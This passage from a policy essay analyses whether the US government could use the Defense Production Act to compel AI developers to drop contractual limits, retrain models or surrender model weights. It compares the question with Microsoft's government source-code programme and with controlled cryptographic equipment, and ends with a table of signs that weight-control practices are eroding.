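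Rozenshtein considers two demands the Pentagon might have made of Anthropic: to supply Claude without its contractual restrictions, or to retrain it without its built-in ones. He does not discuss an order to hand over the weights. The last row of the table applies his reasoning to that case.

| Demand | Best argument for the government | Main obstacle | Does the government get the file? |
|---|---|---|---|
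| Priority access to the existing service | This is the act's everyday use | Very little | No |
| Claude without the contractual limits | It is the same model on different terms | The limits may be part of the product | No |
| Claude retrained to refuse less | The act covers the development of critical technology | A retrained model looks like a new product, and the order may violate free speech | Not necessarily |
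| A copy of the weights | The file exists, so nobody has to make anything new | The developer may not supply such copies to anyone | Yes |

The government has a strong textual argument on contractual limits because the allocation power is so broad. Its case for forced retraining is weaker. Under the major questions doctrine, US courts doubt that an agency has a vast new power unless Congress has clearly granted it. Rozenshtein also compares forced retraining with the FBI's 2015 and 2016 attempts to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones. One judge refused such an order, but the FBI was relying on a law that gave it less authority than this act would. AP quotes Joel Dodge, a lawyer who studies industrial policy, as saying that no government has used the act to make a company produce something it considered unsafe.

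Past deliveries could matter in a case about the weights themselves. The regulation that implements the act normally lets a company reject an order for "an item not supplied", unless the Commerce Department directs otherwise. A developer that has never given a customer its weights could argue that it does not supply them. OpenAI would find this harder to argue after its delivery to Los Alamos, though it could answer that supplying one older reasoning model to one laboratory does not mean it supplies its current flagship. OpenAI's delivery would not weaken Anthropic's position, because the exception depends on what the company receiving the order supplies.

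The same regulation gives developers a reason to use consistent terms. A company may normally refuse a buyer that will not meet its "regularly established terms of sale". If a developer always required hardware protection and deletion when a contract ends, it could cite those terms against an order for an unprotected copy. The Commerce Department could override this objection too, but it would have to do so openly.

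The government might also send an order to a cloud company that already holds the weights. Nobody has tested whether the act lets the government use one company's machines to obtain another company's property. A copy of the weights alone would not give the department the next version of the model or the engineers who maintain the software. A military that wants a current model would probably find an order to provide a service more useful than an order for a copy.

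None of this reached a court, because on 27 February the government instead told its agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Rozenshtein argues that Hegseth did not need to win in court if the threat was credible enough to change the company's behaviour. It was not credible enough to do that. Other developers did accept the department's terms, but several had done so before the threat, so it cannot explain their decisions.

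The act may lapse. Rozenshtein wrote in February that it was due to expire in September 2026, while Phillips (2026), in *Powerful Cold War-era tool Trump could use in an AI emergency*, gave the expiry date as December. Phillips also reported expert warnings that nobody had tested such powers on frontier models.

### Microsoft's source code

Microsoft faced a similar choice with Windows, whose source code was among the company's most valuable secrets. Some governments worried about hidden back doors, and many were considering Linux, which was free and whose code anyone could read. In January 2003 Microsoft began letting approved governments examine the Windows source code at no charge. Russia and NATO were among the first to sign up, and China soon followed.

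Officials could read the code under controlled conditions but had no right to alter it or issue their own version of Windows. Microsoft later opened "transparency centres" in the United States, Belgium, Singapore, China and Brazil, where visitors could inspect code in secure rooms. The programme grew to more than 40 countries and international organisations. Microsoft added the code of its Office software in 2004.

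Sharing therefore spread to more countries and more products, and became something states could demand. Reuters reported in 2017 that Cisco, IBM and SAP had let Russia review the source code of security products as a condition of selling them there, while Symantec had stopped taking part because of the risk. The limits on copying code held up better than the limits on who could see it. When part of the code of two older Windows versions leaked in 2004, Microsoft said the government programme was not the source, and press reports traced the leak to a software company that had licensed the code.

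The Windows programme supports the worry that once one government gets an exception, many others will expect one. It also suggests that a company can keep its terms firm as it adds customers. But officials can learn a lot from reading source code and almost nothing from reading weights. For a closed model, the closest equivalent is letting officials visit and test it on the developer's machines, which would give a suspicious government some reassurance without giving it a copy. That would not be enough for a government that wants to run the model on secret documents.

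### Controlled cryptographic equipment

Encryption machines are a closer match for weights in one respect, because the customer must hold the machine to use it. In 1985 the US government created the category of "controlled cryptographic item" for secure telephones, radios and similar equipment. An item is unclassified while it contains no secret key, which makes it easier to issue to contractors and ordinary offices, but the government still tracks it by serial number until it is destroyed. Each organisation that holds the equipment appoints someone to account for it, counts it regularly and reports any loss. Nobody may pass an item to a foreign government without official approval.

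After 1987, one secure telephone, the STU-III, went to hundreds of thousands of offices in government and industry, and allies also received approved equipment. The rules spread with the equipment because the state that issued it also wrote the rules and could punish people who broke them. A developer that delivers weights to a government is in the opposite position because the customer is the more powerful party.

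Losses also do less damage to a well-designed encryption system than to model weights. The system's designers assume an enemy will eventually capture a machine, as North Korea did when it seized the American spy ship *Pueblo* in 1968, and rely on the keys to keep messages secret. Users change the keys often, so a stolen key normally exposes only messages from a limited period. Weights are not divided into a machine and a replaceable key, so anyone who steals the file has the whole secret.

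Even strict accounting for encryption keys did not stop John Walker, a trusted US Navy communications specialist, from selling them to the Soviet Union for about 17 years before his arrest in 1985. The Navy kept using encryption equipment because it could issue new keys and tighten the rules. A developer whose weights leaked from a host site could not disable the stolen copy by issuing new weights, and would have to rely on the stolen model becoming outdated.

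Developers could still borrow the accounting by keeping a register of every copy outside their control, with its version, its location and the person responsible for it. Each site could confirm its entries twice a year, and a classified site might have to appear under a code name. Developers could use the register to see whom to warn and whether old versions were accumulating, though it would not prevent theft.

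### Signs of erosion or containment

Several developments would show whether government deliveries are changing the wider practice. The table gives the public position in late 2026.

| Sign | What it would suggest | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A newer closed model on a government's own machine | Erosion | None announced |
| A foreign government with its own copy of a closed frontier model | Erosion | None confirmed |
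| Closed frontier models in data centres run by private customers or small cloud companies | Erosion, perhaps for commercial reasons | On offer, with Google's Gemini |
| An official demand for the weights themselves | Erosion | None known; the February threat concerned the use of Claude |
| Published terms that keep weights off customers' machines | Containment | OpenAI's agreement with the Defense Department is cloud-only |
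| Standard public conditions for copies held elsewhere, such as a register | Containment | None published |
| Proof that a site deleted an old copy | Containment | None public |

Google's offer, which Cirrascale now sells from its own data centres, is the clearest sign that the practice of keeping weights in-house is weakening. Selling a closed model to a bank would depart further from that practice than another delivery to a weapons laboratory would, because there are far more banks and most are less well guarded. But the Los Alamos delivery had little influence on Google's offer, and hardware protection may prevent some hosts from reading the weights. Google's offer is therefore better evidence that the practice was already weak than that governments weakened it.

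The lack of public evidence is harder to interpret. A weapons laboratory does not have to announce an update, and an intelligence agency would have little reason to reveal that it held a copy of any model's weights. Public silence is more informative about allied governments, which tend to advertise their sovereign AI projects, and about private customers, whose suppliers want publicity.

The laboratory's new supercomputers, Mission and Vision, should provide better evidence when they enter full use in 2027 and 2028. If a developer installs its current closed model on either, the delivery of o3 will look like the first in a series. Congress will also have to decide whether to renew the Defense Production Act. If a new version named model weights among the things a president can allocate, the law would govern who possesses them.
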